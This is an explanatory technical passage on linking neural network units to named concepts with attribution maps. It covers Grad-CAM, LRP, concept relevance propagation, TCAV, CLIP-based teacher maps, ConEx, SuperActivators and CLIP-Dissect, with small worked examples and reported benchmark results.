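# Linking a neural network's internal features to named concepts with attribution maps

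## Internal features, attribution maps and weak labels

A neural network that classifies images passes the pixels through a series of layers and outputs a score for each class. Each layer consists of many small components called *units*. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output of the network or to the activation of one unit. Researchers use these maps to connect a network's internal features with *concepts*, which are properties or things that people can name, such as "striped" or "beak". Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and does not automatically apply to language models.

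A unit in a neural network has an index, some weights and a record of when it was active, but no name. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) identified channel 274 in one layer of the image classifier VGG-16 with "fur" only after looking at the image segments for which that channel mattered most.

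The most direct way to link units to concepts is to have people mark every concept in every image, then check which units respond to which marks. Network Dissection, an early method that does this, used 63,305 images with a semantic label on every pixel, according to *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019). Few projects can pay for that much labeling, and the method can't identify a concept that nobody labeled. Researchers have therefore turned to *weak supervision*, which uses cheap, indirect or noisy training signals, such as a class name or another model's prediction.

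### Channels, directions and units with several meanings

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. In a layer with 1,024 channels on a 14×14 grid, each grid position has 1,024 activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel. A direction in this space is a weighted mixture of channels, and it can also carry information about the input. The term *internal feature* covers both single channels and directions.

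*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons for thinking of features as directions. On its account, if features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are present, the layer's activation vector is roughly $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where each $W_i$ is the direction of one feature. Sometimes a feature's direction coincides with an axis, and then one unit has one clean meaning, but often it does not. Units with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models have polysemantic units too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

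One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this seldom causes problems when the features are rarely active together.

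The paper calls it very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. A polysemantic unit is also not proof of superposition, because features can lie at an angle to the axes even when there are enough axes for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, a name for a polysemantic unit may fit only some of the inputs that activate it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network meant to undo the mixing. It learns to rebuild a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each dictionary entry, or latent, becomes a new unit to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked 481 participants to find the visual pattern shared by the images that most activated a unit, then pick it out in new images. Participants did better with directions from dictionaries of this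 general type than with single neurons in both of the image classifiers studied, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The case against single neurons is weaker in language models, where Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders do.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

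One can also start from a name and look for its direction, rather than start from a unit and look for its name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do this with example pictures in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "striped", an analyst runs photos of striped things and random photos through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the classifier's decision boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept vector* for "striped" at that layer.

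The vector alone shows that the layer carries information about stripes, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it. So Kim and colleagues added a test called TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which measures how the class score changes when the activations move a little way along the vector:

$$D_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activation for image $x$, $h_k$ turns that activation into the score for class $k$, and $v_C$ is the concept vector, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which $D_{C,k}(x)$ is positive, regardless of its size. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" would mean that moving the activation a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nine out of ten zebra images.

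Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, against different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, this check rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to find that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell". But the vector captures whatever the examples have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photos of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes.

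### Four ways to compute an attribution map

TCAV yields one number per concept and class, with no location in the image. Attribution maps supply the location.

The oldest of the four methods here is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, in which the weight on a pixel shows directly how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The map takes the gradient's magnitude at each pixel, and for colour images the largest magnitude across the colour channels $q$:

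$$M_{ij} = \max_q \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}} \right|_{I=I_0}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. One backward pass through the network is enough. The result measures sensitivity: a pixel scores high if a small change to it would move the class score a lot.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, reads the map off the network's last layers. It needs a particular architecture, in which the network pools each channel of the last convolutional layer into a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that one can apply the same weights before pooling, at each position separately:

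$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. The cells of the map add up to the class score (leaving aside a constant bias term), so each cell is a share of the score in the literal sense. To get this property Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy.

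Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the fixed weights with averaged gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the grid of channel $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, $y^c$ is the class score, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM drops the negatives because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. The averaged gradients match CAM's weights on CAM's own architecture. The map is coarse, 14×14 cells for VGG-16, and software stretches it to the size of the image. Grad-CAM became so widely useful because $y^c$ can be any differentiable quantity, such as a word in a caption, a similarity score, or the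 activation of a single unit.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each of its inputs $i$ the amount

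$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the input's activation and $w_{ik}$ the weight between them. Inputs that contributed more receive more, and an input that pushed against the total receives relevance of the opposite sign. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

The formula breaks down when the denominator is close to zero, so practitioners add a small term $\varepsilon$ to it, with the same sign as the sum, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. This makes the division safe but loses some relevance. Bach and colleagues also define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules satisfy, so two LRP maps of the same prediction can differ. The choice of rule has mattered a good deal for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *A Close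 Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations skipped the redistribution through the feed-forward blocks.

### A worked example on a 2×2 grid

In a small example, a network's last convolutional layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid. Channel A is 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and channel B is 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The class weights are 1 for A and −0.5 for B, so sum pooling gives a class score of 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

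| Cell | Channel A | Channel B | CAM | Negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The CAM cells add up to 1, the class score. In Grad-CAM, the gradient is 1 in every cell of channel A and −0.5 in every cell of channel B, so the averaged weights equal the class weights. The ReLU then leaves only the top left cell. This removes the evidence against the class from the map, so the cells no longer add up to the score.

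LRP starts with a relevance of 1 and assigns 1 × 2/1 = 2 to the top left and 1 × (−1)/1 = −1 to the bottom right, the same values as CAM. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the value the histopathology paper used for its classification layer, these shrink to 1 and −0.5, so half the relevance is lost. The loss is this large only because the toy score is so small. The input gradient, with the two channels treated as the input in place of pixels, is 1 in all four cells. Raising channel A slightly in any cell would raise the score by the same amount, even if the cell is now empty.

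Three of the four methods thus place the evidence for the class at top left, but none identifies the concept it stands for. Channel A might respond to beaks, to the colour yellow, or to both, and the map would look the same in each case. Achtibat and colleagues met this problem with a photo of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The attribution map highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the classifier relied on colour, shape or both.

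A concept vector names what affects the class score but, unlike an attribution map, doesn't show where it is in the image. Suppose that example pictures give "striped" the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the space of the two pooled channels. Moving one unit in this direction changes the class score by 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the concept counts in favour of the class even though channel B counts against it.

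Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an attribution map which concept a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each had relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people looked at two types of gradient-based attribution map and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only three classes and did not test Grad-CAM or LRP, but it is a good reason to be wary of reading concepts off a heatmap by eye.

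### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

The missing names can come from a *vision-language model*, which learns from images together with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). By their figures, two of the standard hand-labelled datasets have only about 100,000 training photos each.

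CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both end in a vector of the same length. Training works on batches of *N* pairs. The encoders turn the images into vectors $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ and the texts into vectors $t_1, \ldots, t_N$, all scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot t_j$ is the cosine of the angle between image *i* and text *j*. Of the $N^2$ possible pairings only *N* are real. For each image, the loss is

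$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s\, u_i \cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s\, u_i \cdot t_j)}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor that the model also learns. Lowering this loss pulls an image towards its own text and pushes it away from the other texts in the batch. A matching loss does the same for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong texts to be told apart from.

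CLIP scores a new image against a phrase by encoding both and taking the cosine between the encodings. With several phrases, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", it multiplies the cosines by $s$ and converts them into probabilities. This can turn small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. At $s = 100$, the maximum allowed in training, cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 become probabilities of about 99.3% and 0.7%. The probabilities are relative to the phrases supplied, so one phrase can score highest even if none fits the image. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

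The score applies to the whole image because captions do not include coordinates. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) applied Grad-CAM to the similarity between image and phrase to get a region. The resulting map divided each 224×224-pixel image into a 7×7 grid, with each cell 32 pixels wide. A map of the region a prompt refers to is called a *teacher map* when it is used as a training target for another classifier.

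### Supervision from weak to strong

Labels differ in how much they specify about each image. The table orders them from weak to strong, using bird photographs as an example.

| Supervision | What goes in | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One task word | "bird", once for the whole dataset | Where the bird is and which of its traits matter |
| Class names | "landbird" or "waterbird" for each image | Where the bird is and which traits separate the classes |
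| Concept lists proposed by a language model | "webbed feet", "long bill" and so on for each class | Whether the trait is visible in this image, and where |
| Boxes | A rectangle around each bird or part | Which pixels inside the rectangle belong to it |
| Pixel masks | The exact outline of each bird or part | Whether the classifier uses what lies inside |

More detailed labels are not always more reliable. A concept list contains more detail than a class name, but the added detail is a language model's guess about what birds of that class usually look like. It may not match a particular photo, for example if the bird's feet are under water. Labels towards the bottom of the table also take much more work to produce. Petryk and colleagues could write their phrases once, before training, while boxes and masks require someone to work through the images one at a time.

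Weak labels can train a network to locate objects, though less accurately than box labels. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the hot spots of CAM maps from a network trained only on image-level class labels. On a standard benchmark in which a method must both name and box an object, with five attempts per image, their best version failed on 37.1% of images. AlexNet, an older network trained on boxes, failed on 34.2%. The fully supervised version of GoogLeNet, the network they used, failed on 26.7%. That ten-point gap is the better measure of how much accuracy is lost by training without boxes.

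Turning any of these labels into a classifier that relies on a named concept takes four steps. The first is to locate the part of the image that activates a unit or supports a prediction. The second is to name what is there, by hand or with a model such as CLIP. The third is to train the classifier with the named region or concept as part of its loss. The fourth is to test whether the classifier now depends on the concept, since training can change the map without changing the reasons for the prediction. Errors in early steps carry into later ones, so a map that highlights the wrong region leads to a wrong name, which the classifier then learns.

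## Finding the part of an image that a unit responds to

An ordinary attribution map combines every unit's contribution to a prediction. Finding what one unit responds to requires separating its contribution from the others. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) does this with a small change to LRP. Achtibat and colleagues introduced CRP in the paper that discusses the "fur" channel and the northern flicker.

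### Following relevance through one unit

CRP begins with a normal forward pass, which records every unit's activation. The analyst picks an output to explain, such as "dog", and LRP passes that output's relevance backwards layer by layer. At the layer that contains the unit of interest, CRP sets the relevance of all the other units to zero. The backward pass then continues with what remains, and the scores that arrive at the pixels form the map for that unit. In the notation used earlier for LRP, the rule becomes

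$$R_{i \leftarrow k}(x \mid \theta) = m_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\theta$ is the list of conditions, for example the class "dog" and the channel "fur". The mask $m_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is on the list and 0 if it is not. In layers with no listed units, every $m_k$ is 1 and the rule is plain LRP. In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps or drops a whole channel, since the same filter produced all its cells. Two channels chosen in the same layer combine like "or", because relevance can pass through either, while channels chosen in different layers combine like "and".

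In the 2×2 example, LRP gave 2 to channel A at the top left and −1 to channel B at the bottom right. Conditioning on A leaves only the 2, and conditioning on B leaves only the −1. The two maps add up to the class score of 1, so the sum of each map is that channel's contribution. CRP adds little here because the channels are active in different cells. If channel B's activation moves to the top left, the ordinary map has a single 1 in that cell, while CRP splits it into 2 from A and −1 from B. The ordinary map doesn't show that the cell contains evidence both for and against the class.

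Adding up the relevance in a map can also correct a misleading impression from its colours. In a dog photo that Achtibat and colleagues analysed, the "fur" channel contributed more to the class "dog" than the "eye" channel did. The eye looked more important in the ordinary map because its relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, which made them bright, while the fur's relevance was spread over a large area.

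The ordinary map for the northern flicker highlighted the head. CRP assigned a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel to the head, two "dots" channels to the torso, and a channel for stripes and elongated dots to the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The researchers chose these names after looking at example images, and they call the choice subjective.

The backward pass can also start at the unit itself, with the unit's activation as the relevance to propagate. The map then shows what made the unit active, regardless of the class. In the 2×2 example, channel B's map has +2 at the bottom right when the pass starts at the channel, because B's pattern is present there, and −1 when it starts at the class score, because the pattern counted against the class.

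### Example images chosen by activation or by relevance

A map locates a unit's pattern in one image, but it usually takes several images side by side to work out what the pattern is. The standard method runs a dataset through the network and keeps the images that activate the unit most. Achtibat and colleagues rank images by the unit's relevance instead. For a channel with cells $i$, the two ranking scores are

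$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x), \qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

Ranking images by a unit's activation can give a different order from ranking them by its relevance, because a strong activation does not always reach the output. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from two units. In an image with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 12$, both units are very active, but the result is zero and neither receives any relevance. In an image with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the result is 2 and the first unit contributes to it. The first image therefore ranks higher by the first unit's activation, but the second ranks higher by its relevance. In one channel of a ResNet classifier, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.111 between the average activation of the channel's neurons and their average relevance. For a single, strongly activating neuron across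 images, the correlation was 0.547.

Ranking images by relevance instead of activation can change the name that a person would give a unit. When the researchers ranked images by activation, one channel of VGG-16 seemed to detect mainly colourful cars, but also bananas and artichokes. When they ranked by relevance, its top three classes were alligator, limousine and crocodile, which suggests a coarse grey texture. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the top alligator image, but it ranked 27th for the ambulance image that activated it most, where it accounted for 0.8% of the relevance.

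Another channel seemed to respond to thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs. The images that ranked highest by relevance for this channel mostly contained lettering. This led the researchers to discover that the network was using faint watermarks in the photos as a cue for several ImageNet classes, including "safe", "whistle" and "can opener". They switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark in a photo of a safe, and found that the watermark had contributed to the prediction but had not decided it. The network also used the white-line channel to recognise real whiskers and webs, so deleting it would have made the network worse at recognising other classes.

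Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of images. Activation shows which patterns excite a unit, and relevance shows which of those patterns the network uses for a given class. Unlike an activation ranking, a relevance ranking depends on the LRP rule used. *VITAL* (2025) multiplies activation by relevance when generating artificial images to illustrate a unit, because background unrelated to the unit can also produce activity in the network.

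### Cropping and masking the examples

Whole photos contain many things besides the pattern a unit responds to. The first step is to crop each photo to the unit's *receptive field*, the part of the input that can affect the unit at the position where it was most active. In deep layers the receptive field can cover most of the image, so Achtibat and colleagues also compute a CRP map inside the crop. They smooth the map and black out the parts of the crop that score below 40% of the map's maximum. An older approach, used in Network Dissection, enlarges the channel's activation grid to the size of the image. This gives a blurrier region and works only for convolutional layers.

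The crops corrected some natural mistakes about what a channel was responding to. In one photo of a bird, the channel was responding to stripes on the breast rather than the bright red dot on the head, which the researchers admit had distracted them too. In a photo of a field of flowers, the channel responded only to some red and orange pots near the bottom left. SemanticLens, a later method for naming units, starts from crops made with CRP.

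Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP maps together with examples chosen by relevance on people recruited online, with 25 participants per explanation method. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
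|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People using Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, did close to what they would have by guessing. But they were the most confident group, at about 77%, which fits what Kim and colleagues found with their captioned pictures. Participants did best with CRP but rated it the least clear, and more than a quarter of the time they still saw an influence of the border where there was none. A border is easy to recognise, so the study is weaker evidence of whether people could tell "grey texture" from "reptile scales".

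### From one channel to a direction

CRP's mask selects channels, but a concept may lie along a direction that mixes many of them. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a concept vector into a map. The method needs no hand-labelled examples. A language model generates visual attributes for each class, and GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase refers to, searches the images for them. The method keeps an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's images and it meets a second threshold for how much of the object it covers. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

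The concept vector is the average activation of 100 outlined segments that show the concept minus the average activation of 100 segments that show other concepts. Kim and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on whole pictures. Elisha and colleagues mask each segment's surroundings at every layer of the network to keep them from affecting the segment's activation. Painting the surroundings black in the image would add artificial edges to the segment.

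The vector at this point has a value for every channel at every position. Averaging over positions leaves one weight $v_k$ per channel, which says how strongly channel $k$ goes with the concept regardless of where the concept appeared in the examples. The map is then a weighted sum of the channel grids $A^k$, built like a CAM map but with concept weights in place of class weights:

$$M(x) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k v_k A^k(x)\big)}{n}\right)$$

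The number $n$ is the highest value that the same weighted sum reaches on the *positive centroid*, the average activation of the concept's own segments. A cell with a value of 1 therefore matches the concept at least as strongly as the best cell of its average example. Without this scaling, a concept with large weights would look more present than one with small weights, so maps for "beak" and "striped" would not be comparable.

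$M$ shows where the concept is, but not whether the classifier uses it. Elisha and colleagues multiply $M$, cell by cell, by $\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(v_k)\,S^k(x)$, where $S^k$ is the LRP relevance of channel $k$ for the class. A cell scores high only if the concept is present there and the cell supports the class.

In the earlier example, "striped" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) over channels A and B. If $n$ is 2, the "striped" map is 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.6 at the top left and 0.8 × 2/2 = 0.8 at the bottom right. The relevance factors are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8. The empty cells are zero throughout.

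| Cell | LRP | CRP, channel A | CRP, channel B | "Striped" map | "Striped" map × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

The stripes are more visible at the bottom right, where they count against the class. Someone who used the "striped" map to explain the prediction would pick the wrong cell.

To explain a whole prediction, the method adds up the maps of all the concepts for the class. It weights each concept by the relative drop in the class probability when the concept's region is set to zero.

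### Two ways to score a map

One way to evaluate such maps is to measure how well they agree with regions that people have annotated. After a threshold turns the map into a region, precision ($P$) is the share of that region that lies inside the annotation, and recall ($R$) is the share of the annotation that the region covers. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is 1 for a perfect match. A related score, intersection over union, divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together.

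The other is *faithfulness*, how well the map reflects what the network computes. The usual check needs no annotation. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the class score drops early, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. In the 2×2 example, emptying the top left cell lowers the class score from 1 to −1, while emptying the bottom right raises it to 2. A map that ranks the top left first therefore does better on a deletion test.

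A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, a faithful map highlights the water and scores poorly against an outline of the bird. Deletion can also mislead, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the class score may fall for that reason alone.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Elisha and colleagues report an insertion score of 59.1 (out of 100) for their method, 58.0 for the best competing attribution method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. The deletion scores were 8.5, 9.5 and 12.7. The method's lead of about one point over the best competitor on each test may come partly from its design, because it sets its concept weights using a small deletion experiment.

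The agreement scores are similarly close, with an intersection over union of 0.76 against 0.75 for the same competitor. Grad-CAM scores 0.58. This test used outlines of whole objects, so it can't confirm that the map for "yellow beak" lies on the beak.

FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, comes closer to testing parts. It can render the same bird without its beak or tail, so removing a part leaves no hole in the image. Its correctness score compares the importance a map gives each part with the change in the class score when that part is missing. ConEx scored 0.64 and Grad-CAM 0.56. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relationship, so these scores correspond to average rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.12. ConEx did best of the methods compared, but its ranking of five body parts matches the network's behaviour only loosely.

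### Why transformers are harder

In a convolutional network, the top-left cell of a channel mostly depends on the top left of the image. This may not hold in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a token. At every layer, an operation called attention can add information from any token to any other. After several layers, the token for one patch may hold information about a distant part of the image. Many vision transformers also compute the prediction from a separate summary token that has no location in the image.

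Elisha and colleagues name two further obstacles, which are that patches can split a small part such as a beak and that attention weights are not a reliable guide to a patch's importance. ConEx builds concept vectors for transformers but produces local maps only for convolutional networks. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a negative result from applying its spatial decomposition to a vision transformer. The concepts rebuilt the transformer's representation well, with an accuracy of 0.98, but the maps were weakly localised and looked more like a general map of the important area than evidence tied to parts.

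Some methods get a location by splitting up the final score. CHILI, from *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), writes CLIP's score for a concept as a sum of contributions, one for each layer, attention head and patch, then adds up each patch's contributions to make the map. Other methods change the model. *ViConEx-Med* (2025) gives a transformer for medical images extra tokens for the concepts and multiplies their attention to each patch by a CAM-like map made from the patch tokens. It works only for models with such tokens, so it can't explain an existing classifier. AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers, corrects the backward pass itself, and later work also uses it as a training signal.

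In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) create new units, called latents, instead of using a network's existing ones. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image and text encoders and on DINO, a vision model trained without text, and force all three to use the same latents for the same input. A latent for "cat" then has a heatmap in both image models and a score for each word of a caption, so text can be used to locate things in images even with DINO. In their main configuration, 84% of the 8,192 latents were active in all three encoders, and the rest were active in none.

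### Using the strongest tokens as the target

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) observe in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that concept vectors give noisy readings in transformers. A token's concept activation is the product of its vector and the concept vector. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the activations for "animal" and "person" were high in the same region, although there was no person. On a dataset of surfaces and materials, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept had higher activations than 98% of unrelated tokens.

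The few strongest activations were much more reliable. The paper traces this to attention heads that both look for a concept and write it back. If token $i$ has concept activation $s_i$, such a head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\gamma s_i s_j)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A token with a high activation gives most weight to other tokens with high activations, so it gains more than a token in the middle does, and the gap widens from layer to layer. After enough layers the top tokens would all receive nearly the same update and their relative differences would fade, but real networks seem to stop before that. The theory does not explain how the first differences arise.

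For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues choose a threshold on validation images and call the tokens above it SuperActivators. Detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photos, checking for a SuperActivator in the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct detected concepts with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly.

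To locate a concept, one first needs a quantity to attribute. Earlier work used the similarity between the image's tokens and the global concept vector $v_c$. Goldberg and colleagues replace $v_c$ with the average of the SuperActivators found in that image:

$$\mu_c(x) = \frac{1}{|Z_c(x)|} \sum_{z \in Z_c(x)} z$$

where $Z_c(x)$ is the set of SuperActivators for concept $c$ in image $x$. A standard attribution method then scores each token by how much it contributes to the similarity with this target. The concept vector describes, say, people in general, while $\mu_c(x)$ describes the person in this photo. The comparison leaves out images in which no token passed the threshold, so the results say nothing about concepts that the detector missed.

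The table gives results for the Llama model on COCO, with concept vectors from linear classifiers. Each cell shows the score with the global vector, then the score with the SuperActivators. LIME and SHAP both estimate a token's contribution by removing different combinations of tokens.

| Attribution method | F1 for location | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
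| LIME | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.397 → 0.438 | 0.007 → 0.005 |
| SHAP | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.403 → 0.439 | 0.006 → 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.397 → 0.437 | 0.009 → 0.006 |

The average F1 over the study's nine attribution methods rose from 0.40 to 0.43, but Grad-CAM did not improve. Insertion scores improved in all 32 combinations of dataset and method, half of them on text, and deletion scores improved or stayed the same. But these tests measure similarity to the target rather than a class score. An average of an image's own tokens is likely to resemble that image more than a global vector does, which could raise the insertion score even if the tokens were ranked no better.

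Colouring each patch by its raw activation for the global concept vector, without attribution, can locate a concept better than attribution maps do. On COCO, this simpler baseline reached an F1 of 0.65 with the Llama model, above all nine attribution methods with either target. For concept vectors from linear classifiers, the raw activations beat the best SuperActivator map in five of the eight pairings of four image datasets with two models. They lost clearly on the surfaces dataset, by 0.31 to 0.68 with Llama. The raw activations are worth trying first if the aim is only to outline a concept in a transformer. They do not show which parts of the input produced the activation, and neither they nor the SuperActivator maps show whether a classifier's decision depends on the concept.

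## Naming a unit from the images that activate it

Maps and crops narrow down what a unit responds to, but in most of the work described so far, a person had to look at them and choose a word. This is impractical for a whole network, since the last layer of a ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels. Automatic naming methods instead compare a unit's activations, or the images that cause them, with a list of candidate words.

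Network Dissection makes this comparison pixel by pixel, as Oikarinen and Weng (2022) describe in *CLIP-Dissect*. It enlarges a channel's activation grid and keeps the pixels whose values are in the channel's top 0.5% across the dataset. It then computes the intersection over union between this region and the hand-labelled region for each concept. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, so two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area.

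### Replacing pixel labels with CLIP scores

CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and Weng propose, needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. It has three steps:

1. Encode every image and every word with CLIP and multiply the vectors. This gives a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word, where $P_{ij}$ says how well word $j$ fits image $i$.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the unit's average activation on each. This gives one column of numbers for the unit.
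3. Compare the unit's column with each column of $P$ and choose the word whose column is most similar.

The results depend heavily on how similarity is measured in the third step. The cosine between the two columns worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. A better score for the word $t$ and the unit $k$ is

$$\text{sim}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

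where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the unit most, and the probabilities come from the CLIP scores. The first term is high if the word fits those images. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, counts against words that fit almost any image. Oikarinen and Weng use a soft version, in which an image can belong to $B_k$ to a degree.

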